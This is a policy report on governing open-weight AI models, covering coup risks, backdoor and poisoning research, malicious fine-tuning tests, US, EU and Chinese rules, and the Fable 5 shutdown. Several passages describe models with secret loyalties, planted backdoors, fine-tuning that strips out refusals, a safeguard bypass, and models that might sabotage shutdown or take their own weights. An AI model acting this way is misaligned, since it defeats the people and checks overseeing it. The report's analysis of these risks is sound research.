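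A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train a model to be loyal to her, then have it build the same loyalty into its successors, including those the company sells to the army. A small group could also keep the strongest models to itself and use them for hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and outsiders might not know how capable the unreleased ones are.

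Solving alignment in the narrow sense doesn't prevent any of this, because a model aligned with a plotter would only help the plotter more reliably. A developer could instead train the model to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. But whoever controls the training can undo that, and in a constitutional crisis people may disagree about what the law is. Forethought points out that the danger also exists if alignment fails. The plotters might take power with the help of a model that only appears loyal, and later lose that power to the model.

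The argument depends on AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as strategy and weapons development. Two of the three routes to a coup also require governments or armies to have handed a great deal of work to AI. Nobody knows how likely a coup would then be, but the people attempting it would not have to steal anything or get past any safeguards.

Publishing the weights would only partly protect against a coup. Citizens, journalists and opposition parties would also have a capable model, which would reduce the plotters' advantage. But a company's best unreleased model would still be ahead of the published one. Computing power would also remain concentrated, which *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) identifies as a reason that open models don't spread influence widely. A government with large datacentres could run millions of copies of the published model,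 while most citizens could barely run one. The government could also remove the model's refusal to help with a coup, and no developer would have a record of the government's requests.

Forethought recommends sharing strategic abilities widely, giving hacking abilities first to those who protect critical systems, and putting military abilities under several government bodies, rather than publishing everything. For dangerous abilities in general, it wants several trusted parties to have access, such as auditors, safety institutes and legislators from all the main political parties. The risk of a coup is high if only one actor has access, but giving everyone access would include terrorists. Sharing with a limited group lowers the risk of a coup and adds much less risk of terrorism than publishing would, provided that the members are independent enough to check one another.

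### What outside researchers can do with the weights

A researcher who uses a closed service normally sees only the model's answers. With the weights, the researcher can also examine and change the model's internal activity, and retrain the model. Much of what is known about how safeguards fail comes from such experiments, including TamperBench, on open-weight models.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers disabled a backdoor, or hidden trigger, in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights. They found that adding a certain pattern to the model's internal activity almost completely stopped the trigger from working. They then translated the pattern for two larger models, one of them from a different family, and the trigger's success rate in those models fell from about 100% to under 5%. The computing cost less than $80, so a student could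 have afforded the experiment, but not run it through a chat service, which gives users no access to a model's internal activity.

Another team transferred similar patterns from Llama models with 1 billion or 3 billion weights to one with 8 billion, which is less than a three-hundredth of the size of Kimi K3. Upadhyay and colleagues expect the results to carry over to frontier models because large and small models seem to represent ideas in similar ways. This is plausible, but these experiments did not test it on models close to that size.

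Outsiders have also found flaws in open models just by prompting them. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. When a prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet or the Uyghurs, the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws, even if the subject had nothing to do with the task. Testers could find this through a closed service too, but when they have the weights, the developer can't alter the model during the tests or see their prompts.

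Even so, nobody can yet reliably tell what a model does by reading the billions of numbers in its weights, the way a programmer can read source code. The Manhattan Institute cites research by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that as few as 250 doctored documents in the training data can plant a backdoor. The think tank considers it challenging, if not impossible, to verify that an open model has no backdoors. Forethought wants auditors who look for secret loyalties to have the training data, the code and its change history as well as the model itself. Open-weight developers rarely publish all of these, so an auditor with full access to a closed model could learn more than the public can learn from an open one.

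### Does restriction only move the risk?

Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative could move the risk to places where it is harder to see. He points out that closed models share some of open models' weakness if their developers offer fine-tuning as a service. Qi and colleagues showed that ten harmful examples could undo a model's refusals. One of the models they tested was OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they retrained through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20.

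Withholding the weights therefore achieves little if customers can retrain the model as they like. But GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. A company that offers fine-tuning can also inspect the customer's training data, test the retrained model, or stop offering fine-tuning for its most dangerous models.

Gomes is more persuasive about dependence. A 2024 study he cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud datacentres, and only 30 of those offer the chips used for AI. The United States has about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's large AI clusters and China about 15%. Most other countries can't train a frontier model. Without open weights, their hospitals and ministries could use one only by sending data to foreign companies.

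Gomes's evidence that restrictions displace risk is more indirect. He cites the smuggling of Nvidia chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff were using forbidden AI tools. These examples show that people evade rules about chips and chatbots, but not what they would do if nobody published a comparable model. At present there are several other suppliers, most of them Chinese, so a restriction in one country would probably move many users to those suppliers' models. A restriction that covered every developer near the frontier would leave users with fewer alternatives. Gomes accepts that limits on access can reduce real risks, particularly from extreme capabilities.

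### Anthropic's reply, and who profits

Dario Amodei replied to the letter for Anthropic on 27 July 2026, writing that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed that they widen access to AI, increase competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He also argued that banning American businesses from using them would be unlikely to stop terrorists and criminals, since few of them are legitimate American businesses.

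Amodei's greatest fear is also concentrated power, but in the hands of authoritarian governments. He thinks the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services. Whether Chinese companies also publish weights doesn't affect that danger. He prefers chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

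He doubts that broad access favours defenders, and he also disputes the letter's claim that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely on both points, and he wants tests before release to settle such questions.

Open weights have made research on safeguards much easier, but that research has mostly shown how easily people with the weights can remove the safeguards. Most of it also used models far smaller than those at the frontier. The benefits to research are therefore a strong argument for publishing the weights of some models, but a weaker one for publishing those of the most capable.

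Both sides would also profit from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells more chips in a world with many small AI builders, and Meta's open models undercut its rivals without hurting its advertising business, according to the Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*. OpenAI signed a letter defending distillation, although it had accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of breaching its terms by distilling its models. Anthropic's preferred measures favour companies that already have plenty of computing power. Amodei says that protecting American AI companies from competition has never been his goal. But *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) mentions an older suspicion that closed developers became secretive just as their models became worth money. Because the companies have so much money at stake, the number that sign a letter is poor evidence about safety.

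### Between open and closed

Several proposals would give outsiders some of the benefits of open weights without letting everyone download a frontier model.

Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers of the riskiest models could allow only approved researchers to download them, as biomedical data banks such as UK Biobank do with sensitive data. But Meta shared LLaMA in much this way, and it leaked within weeks. Özcan and colleagues also suggest a sandbox, where researchers can experiment on the model but can't take the weights away, which looks safer for a dangerous model. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, Amodei proposed going further in September 2026, by having outside evaluators from groups such as METR work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees.

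A developer that chooses which outside researchers get access to its model may prefer friendly critics. Access can also be commercially valuable. Anthropic's Project Glasswing let its members use an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, to look for flaws in critical infrastructure. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reports an argument that this exclusive arrangement could break American competition law. An independent body that selected the researchers would reduce both problems.

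Upadhyay and colleagues would instead require every frontier developer to publish a small "analog" of each new model within one to three months, with a security evaluation before each release. The developer would distil the analog from the large model and train it on the same data, but it would have only 0.5% to 5% as many weights. They estimate that an analog with 8 billion weights would cost $92,759. For a model the size of Kimi K3, the analog would need 14 billion to 140 billion weights, so even the smallest would be bigger than the one they priced. An analog at the top of the range might be capable enough to need its own safeguards, while one at the bottom might not show the behaviour that makes the large model worrying.

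A developer could also publish the full model after a delay. In 2024 NTIA, an American government agency, recommended that the government encourage or require audits of the most capable closed models, because their abilities indicate what open models will later be able to do. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) objects to keeping open models permanently behind closed ones, because if AI becomes essential to most work, people will have to rent their tools from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". It still accepts that governments could, if necessary, require an outside evaluation before release. Without that evaluation, a developer following a fixed delay would release a dangerous model even if nobody had found a defence against it.

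American AI companies want Congress to protect them from competition law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (Schnabel and Crane, 2026) supports a bill to ease such cooperation on security, while *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. The Manhattan Institute would grant the protection only if companies that used it published capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

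One aim of publishing models is to compete with China, whose models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The published models would have to be good enough to attract users away from Chinese ones, safe enough to release, and unlikely to reveal the developer's secrets. The Manhattan Institute's *New Policy Memo* admits that only a narrow range of models would meet all three conditions.

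Sometimes a model may not be able to be both safe enough to publish and capable enough to compete. If the evaluators decided that hacking ability like Kimi K3.1 Pro's was too dangerous to publish, an American model would struggle to pass and still compete with Kimi. The evaluators could pass it because an equally dangerous model was already public, and the extra harm might well be small. But the least cautious developer would then set the standard for everyone else.

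## What rules could apply before a model is released?

Nobody can recall published weights, so a rule meant to keep dangerous ones from the public has to take effect before the developer posts them. The rule needs a test of what other people could turn the model into, a standard for passing, and somebody with the power to stop a release. OpenAI showed in 2025 that a developer can run such a test. As of December 2026, no federal law in the United States sets the standard or gives anyone the power to stop a release, and the European Union's law does so only in part.

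### Testing the most dangerous version of a model

Developers of open models have often reported how frequently their models refuse unsafe requests. This is a poor measure of the risk, because anyone with the weights can cheaply remove the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) used a more suitable test, which they call malicious fine-tuning. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, they retrained it to be as dangerous as they could make it and measured the result.

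Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could collect specialised data but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to 0% without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 problems from hacking competitions. They used the same training system that OpenAI used for its own reasoning models, so few real attackers would have had better tools.

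The standard for passing came from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which says a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so o3 was the main point of comparison.

On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the other three. On four more tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, then one of the strongest open-weight models. Retraining barely improved its hacking, and no version did better than o3. In five simulated computer networks, every model scored 0% unless the testers gave it hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level competition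 problem to solve three-quarters of them.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes how the company used these results. OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability, and its Safety Advisory Group concluded that they could not. The company also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. Another open model already scored at or near the same level on most tests, so OpenAI went ahead with the release.

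The study is good evidence of what an attacker could have done with the model in mid-2025, but weaker evidence of what one could do later. Most of the model's hacking failures came from general faults, such as losing track of time, misusing tools and giving up too early, which better training methods might since have fixed. Wallace and colleagues also didn't try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. On the other hand, they didn't retrain the rival open models, which therefore looked weaker than they were, so gpt-oss probably added less risk than the comparison suggests.

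OpenAI's open model was also not far below the company's High threshold for biology. In July 2025, a month before the model's release, OpenAI began treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Open models were less than a year behind closed ones, so an open model would probably reach that level soon.

OpenAI set the standard, ran the test and made the decision itself. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object to this lack of outside oversight in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* But within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations.

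Moonshot did somewhat better in 2026, when it gave hacking scores for versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro with and without hacking material removed. A worst-case test would also measure the released model after someone had trained the missing skills back in. The score of the version that kept the material only roughly indicates what an attacker with similar data might achieve.

### Which models should have to pass?

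The simplest way to decide which models need testing is by the amount of computation used to train them. For a language model, this is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 is there because each weight takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when training corrects it. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is just above the threshold in the EU's AI Act, 10^25, but only about an eighth of the 10^26 in California's law.

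| Rule | What brings a model under it |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill) | More than 10^26 training operations |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House bill) | More than $100 million of computing, and a hosted service earning at least $500 million a year |
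| US executive order of June 2026 | Performance on a classified test of hacking ability |

Developers can estimate how much computation a training run will use before it begins, so they know early which rules will apply. But computation is a poor measure of danger, and it gets worse over time. If better training methods keep halving the computation needed for a given capability about every eight months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need only 10^25 in about 27 months. A fixed threshold would no longer cover models as capable as those it was meant to apply to. Distillation can reduce the computation further.

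A regulator can instead measure dangerous abilities directly. This is closer to what matters, but the result depends on what the regulator tests and how hard the testers try. The American order covers only hacking, so a model that was weak at hacking but very good at virology would fall outside it. The test is classified, which prevents developers from tuning their models to it but also prevents outside researchers from checking whether it is any good.

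A third approach is to ask how much danger a release adds to what people can already download. This makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. But if the rule is applied to one release after another, the danger could rise without limit. Suppose the best open model is 40 points below a dangerous level on some test, and the rule allows each new release to be 4 points better than the last. The tenth release would reach the dangerous level without any release having broken the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well.

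These approaches could be combined. Computation could determine which developers have to run a worst-case test, and the model's ability after retraining could determine whether they may publish it. Added risk would then matter only for models below a fixed limit. Özcan and colleagues propose a similar tiered system, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

### American tests that leave out open models

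President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing programme. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. This part of the order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

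The administration had finished the framework by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. At a closed meeting the next day, officials told American AI companies that it would not cover their Chinese rivals' open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American companies' open models are reportedly exempt too. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) both report the exemption, and Hess adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework.

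As a result, the programme covers only models that a developer could still withdraw if a problem emerged. Thirty days of testing would be most valuable before an irreversible release. But a voluntary programme could not have made Moonshot or Z.ai take part, and the government's testers at CAISI have examined Chinese open models anyway. They can use the results to warn defenders but not to stop a release. The exemption probably matters more for American open models, whose developers might well have agreed to early testing.

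On 29 September, the heads of six American companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of safety checks: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of the four is a condition for publishing weights, and the accord creates no legal duties.

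### A power to block a release

In September, Senate majority leader John Thune was negotiating a bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar that would go much further, requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. They also wanted the government to be able to block the release of an unsafe model, subject to challenge in federal court, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. A few days later, Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the bill would let the commerce secretary demand evidence of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the models.

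Of the American proposals, this one fits open weights best because it could apply before publication. But if the developer challenged the government's order in court and a judge suspended it for even a day, the developer could post the weights, and a later ruling for the government could not undo the release. To prevent this, the bill would have to keep the order in force until the case ended.

No text of the proposal had appeared by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*), and Trump suggested that he would not sign new rules for AI. The talks had stalled by the end of the month (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

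In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would require frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and accept outside audits. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The secretary could use this power before a model is released, but "imminent" may be the wrong standard for open weights, because the danger might appear only months after release.

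### Why a kill switch can't reach a downloaded copy

Two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says that developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use that ability.

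Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes a graduated response, in which the government might first tell a company to block some accounts, reduce a model's computing power or disable one ability, and order a full shutdown only if the danger required it. The government could issue an order if, for example, a model sabotaged an instruction to shut down, gained unauthorised access to its own weights, or caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through unintended conduct. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day, according to Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026).

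All these measures work only on computers that the company controls. They can't stop someone who runs a downloaded copy, and that person could delete any check for shutdown orders that the developer had supplied with the weights. If the developer also sold the model as a service, an order would stop the service but not the downloaded copies. The bill wouldn't cover a developer that only published weights, because it applies to companies that operate a hosted service. The measures also wouldn't work on stolen copies of a closed model.

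The bill could still help with loss of control inside a developer's own datacentres, as its sponsors intended. A related idea from Senator Mark Warner is to prohibit software meant to bypass AI safety controls. That could let prosecutors charge people in the United States who publish tools for removing safeguards, but not people elsewhere.

None of these bills had become law by early December. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Lieu plans to push the kill switch bill in the new session. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that there was still no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Trump can also veto whatever Congress passes.

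### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it by the time they deploy it. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights from unauthorised copying or modification. The law doesn't specify how strong that protection must be. It also doesn't forbid a developer from publishing a dangerous model's weights, as long as the developer describes the risks and follows its framework.

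SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that discovered a foreign state had secretly stolen its weights might therefore have no duty under this provision to tell anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which could have stopped an open release. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature later agreed to replace this ban with duties close to California's, but with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

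Federal law may override state frontier safety laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House package would replace those of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. Trahan's rewritten version would let more protective state laws stand, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). A similar bill in Utah, with the same 10^26 threshold, died in February after the White House wrote to oppose it.

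### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. It excuses open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes above 10^25 training operations. The developer of such a model, open or closed, must:

- evaluate it, including by testing it the way an attacker would
- assess and reduce the systemic risks
- report serious incidents
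- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold, which may be long before release.

The Act does not require anyone to get approval before publishing a model. However, the Commission can demand information, run its own evaluation and, if necessary, restrict a model's availability or order its withdrawal. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A withdrawal order would be useful against an open-weight developer only if it came before the weights were public.

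A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can comply. Developers who follow it must make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning attacks, taking into account how they plan to distribute the model. This is hard to do for an open release, because no known safeguard reliably survives such attacks. Developers must also state which attackers their protections for the weights are meant to stop. These must include at least insiders and non-state outside groups, which is close to RAND's SL3. The protections must stay in place until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

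The Code drops its security requirements for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible as far as theft is concerned, because a thief would gain little. But each stronger open release also reduces the security that the Code requires of closed developers. Meta refused to sign the Code, and a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

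### China

Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so Chinese rules could have the largest effect on what people can download. China's main regulation on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. A company whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. Much of the assessment covers political and other forbidden content.

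The Interim Measures cover running a service, not publishing model weights. Moonshot has to satisfy the authorities before it offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, but the Measures do not require it to show what a foreign criminal could do with a retrained Kimi. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, updated in September 2025, discusses the misuse of open models and the spread of knowledge about weapons, but it is guidance and does not bind developers.

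### Cost, competition and releases abroad

Industry groups object that safety rules cost small firms the most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, made this argument about differing state laws. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* applies it to open-weight developers. The largest companies already have safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees, so a law requiring these would cost them little, while smaller competitors would have to set them up from scratch.

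This is a serious objection to rules that cover everyone, but a weaker one to testing only the most capable models. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker's budget starting at a million dollars, a small fraction of the cost of training a frontier model, so a company that can train one can afford the computing for such a test. Expertise may be harder to obtain, since OpenAI relied on specialised biology data and its own training system. A government laboratory could run the test for developers that lack these, though they would have to trust it with their unreleased weights.

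Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that a legal minimum can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", with companies doing only what the law requires. That could happen where companies already compete on safety, but open-weight developers show little sign of doing so. Several have published strong models without any worst-case test, so even a modest minimum would be an improvement.

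Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, argued that any regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. This is a good reason not to write specific tests into a statute. Congress could instead require a worst-case test and let an agency keep it up to date, much as the June order directs agencies to maintain their hacking benchmark.

The hardest objection to answer is that open releases would move abroad. If American law had blocked every American open release in 2026, people could still have downloaded a more capable Chinese model. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer models in Europe, but the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no business there.

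A national rule would still have some effect. American developers have the strongest closed models, and a law could stop one of them from publishing a model far more capable than anything already available. The United States could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to take down a dangerous foreign model. That would deter casual users, but determined ones would find the file elsewhere, as they did within days of the LLaMA leak.

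## Can controls on chips, exports and copying limit who gets the capability?

Governments have the most control before a model exists, when they can limit the chips a rival needs to train one. They can also make a company switch off a closed model within hours. Once the public has copies of the weights, a government can make the model less convenient to use but can't stop a determined person from using it.

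### Chips and training runs

Training a frontier model takes so many operations that only a large group of specialised chips can finish in a useful time. Suppose a model needs 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just above the EU's threshold, and one chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A single chip would take about 950 years, 1,000 chips would take almost a year, and 10,000 would take about 35 days. A developer with a tenth of its rival's chips can therefore still train the same model, but by the time it finishes, the rival will have moved on to a newer one. The slower developer will also have fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers.

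American controls rely on China struggling to make such chips itself. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party attributes this to weak chipmaking equipment, which leaves Chinese developers with worse chips and less capable models, and dependent on foreign cloud services. Dario Amodei, in Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, called chip controls the most direct way to keep China from overtaking the United States. He added that they make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law, which would include China's open models.

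The United States has not applied these controls consistently. In April 2025, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the Commerce Department began requiring a licence for sales to China of the H20, an Nvidia chip designed for that market. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and three months later the government let sales resume. Since January 2026 the department has considered sales of the much stronger H200 case by case, under conditions that include a cap tied to sales in the United States. Cloud companies that receive the chips must also promise not to transfer weights trained on them, so the control covers models as well as chips. Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that the conditions are hard to enforce and that the sales will help China develop better frontier models.

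Buyers who can't get a licence have other ways to obtain chips. Amodei describes smuggling as rampant. In mid-2026, American officials had to issue an emergency fix for a loophole involving overseas subsidiaries, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*. A crackdown on smuggling wouldn't stop legal sales, and the House committee found that China legally buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and is still the largest market for chipmaking equipment.

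The easiest way around the controls may be to rent chips in another country's datacentre, which lets a Chinese developer train a model without importing any. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to bring such rentals under export law, but the Senate had not passed it by the summer. Cloud companies would have to find out who their customers are, which is difficult when a customer can rent through a shell company.

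Critics say the controls have failed, since Chinese models are so close behind American ones. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls have limited Chinese companies' computing power. But DeepSeek still released a very good model far more cheaply than its American competitors, by using memory more efficiently and training on synthetic data. According to National Law Review, American government testers put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026.

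A lag of eight months doesn't show that the controls did nothing, because nobody knows how long it would have been without them. A few extra months could greatly help people prepare defences against a model that anyone will soon be able to download. Chip controls do much less to limit what people can do with the model once they download it, since many harmful uses need only a few chips.

### The rule on closed weights

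The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration, was the first American export rule to cover model weights. It is mostly remembered for its limits on chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The government would normally refuse a licence unless the destination was on a short list of allied countries. The rule also covered weights that a foreign company had trained abroad in a datacentre built around American AI chips.

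Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the rule divided countries into three tiers. Nobody could export the weights to the third tier, which included China. Elsewhere, only companies headquartered in the first tier could store them, in datacentres that met strict standards for computer security, physical security and staff vetting. Thieves would ignore the export restrictions, so these storage standards would probably have done the most to prevent theft.

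The rule exempted open-weight models. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) explains that the exemption was practical, because nobody can contain weights after publication. A company therefore needed permission to move its model to its own datacentre in much of the world, but not to publish the model's weights.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had stifled American innovation. National Law Review points out that the department only issued a press release and told its staff not to enforce the rule. The text is still in the federal regulations, though many accounts treat it as repealed, and the department could resume enforcement without notice. In mid-2026 the department was planning a replacement that would formally rescind the rule and take effect without public comment.

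### The order that switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable was available to the public, while Mythos was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Within days, researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, later said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

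At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that evening.

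Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the order a misunderstanding. The company said it had seen evidence only of a narrow bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It objected to recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people on such grounds, arguing that the same standard applied across the industry would halt almost every new release. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent legal process.

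The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was. Sacks said it made a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. But when Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, they found the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit code, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, and the government's own testing centre had access to the evidence.

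The dispute ended in stages. On 26 June the department let a list of American organisations use Mythos again, and extended this to their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, after about 19 days. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

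The shutdown hurt people it was meant to protect. About 100 security specialists signed a letter saying that it had taken the best models away from defenders, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*. The day after the order, Z.ai launched its open-weight GLM-5.2 and cited the ban as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models. Its shares rose 33%. At the G7 summit that month, France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that the power to turn off American AI overnight would hurt American companies as well as the economies that depend on them.

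Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes two grounds for restricting a model. A government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do, which was the test Anthropic wanted, or it could restrict any model that has a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because a government that waits for proof may find that the ability has already spread irreversibly. This argument is strong for published weights but weaker for a hosted model such as Fable, which the government could have ordered offline later if the danger had turned out to be real.

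### Is using a hosted model an export?

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. The order was an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without the usual public rulemaking. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two powers. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other covers exports that might help the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to people from every country.

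Both powers require an export. American law counts the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Giving a foreign employee the weights would probably qualify. But someone who uses Fable sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back, and does not receive the weights.

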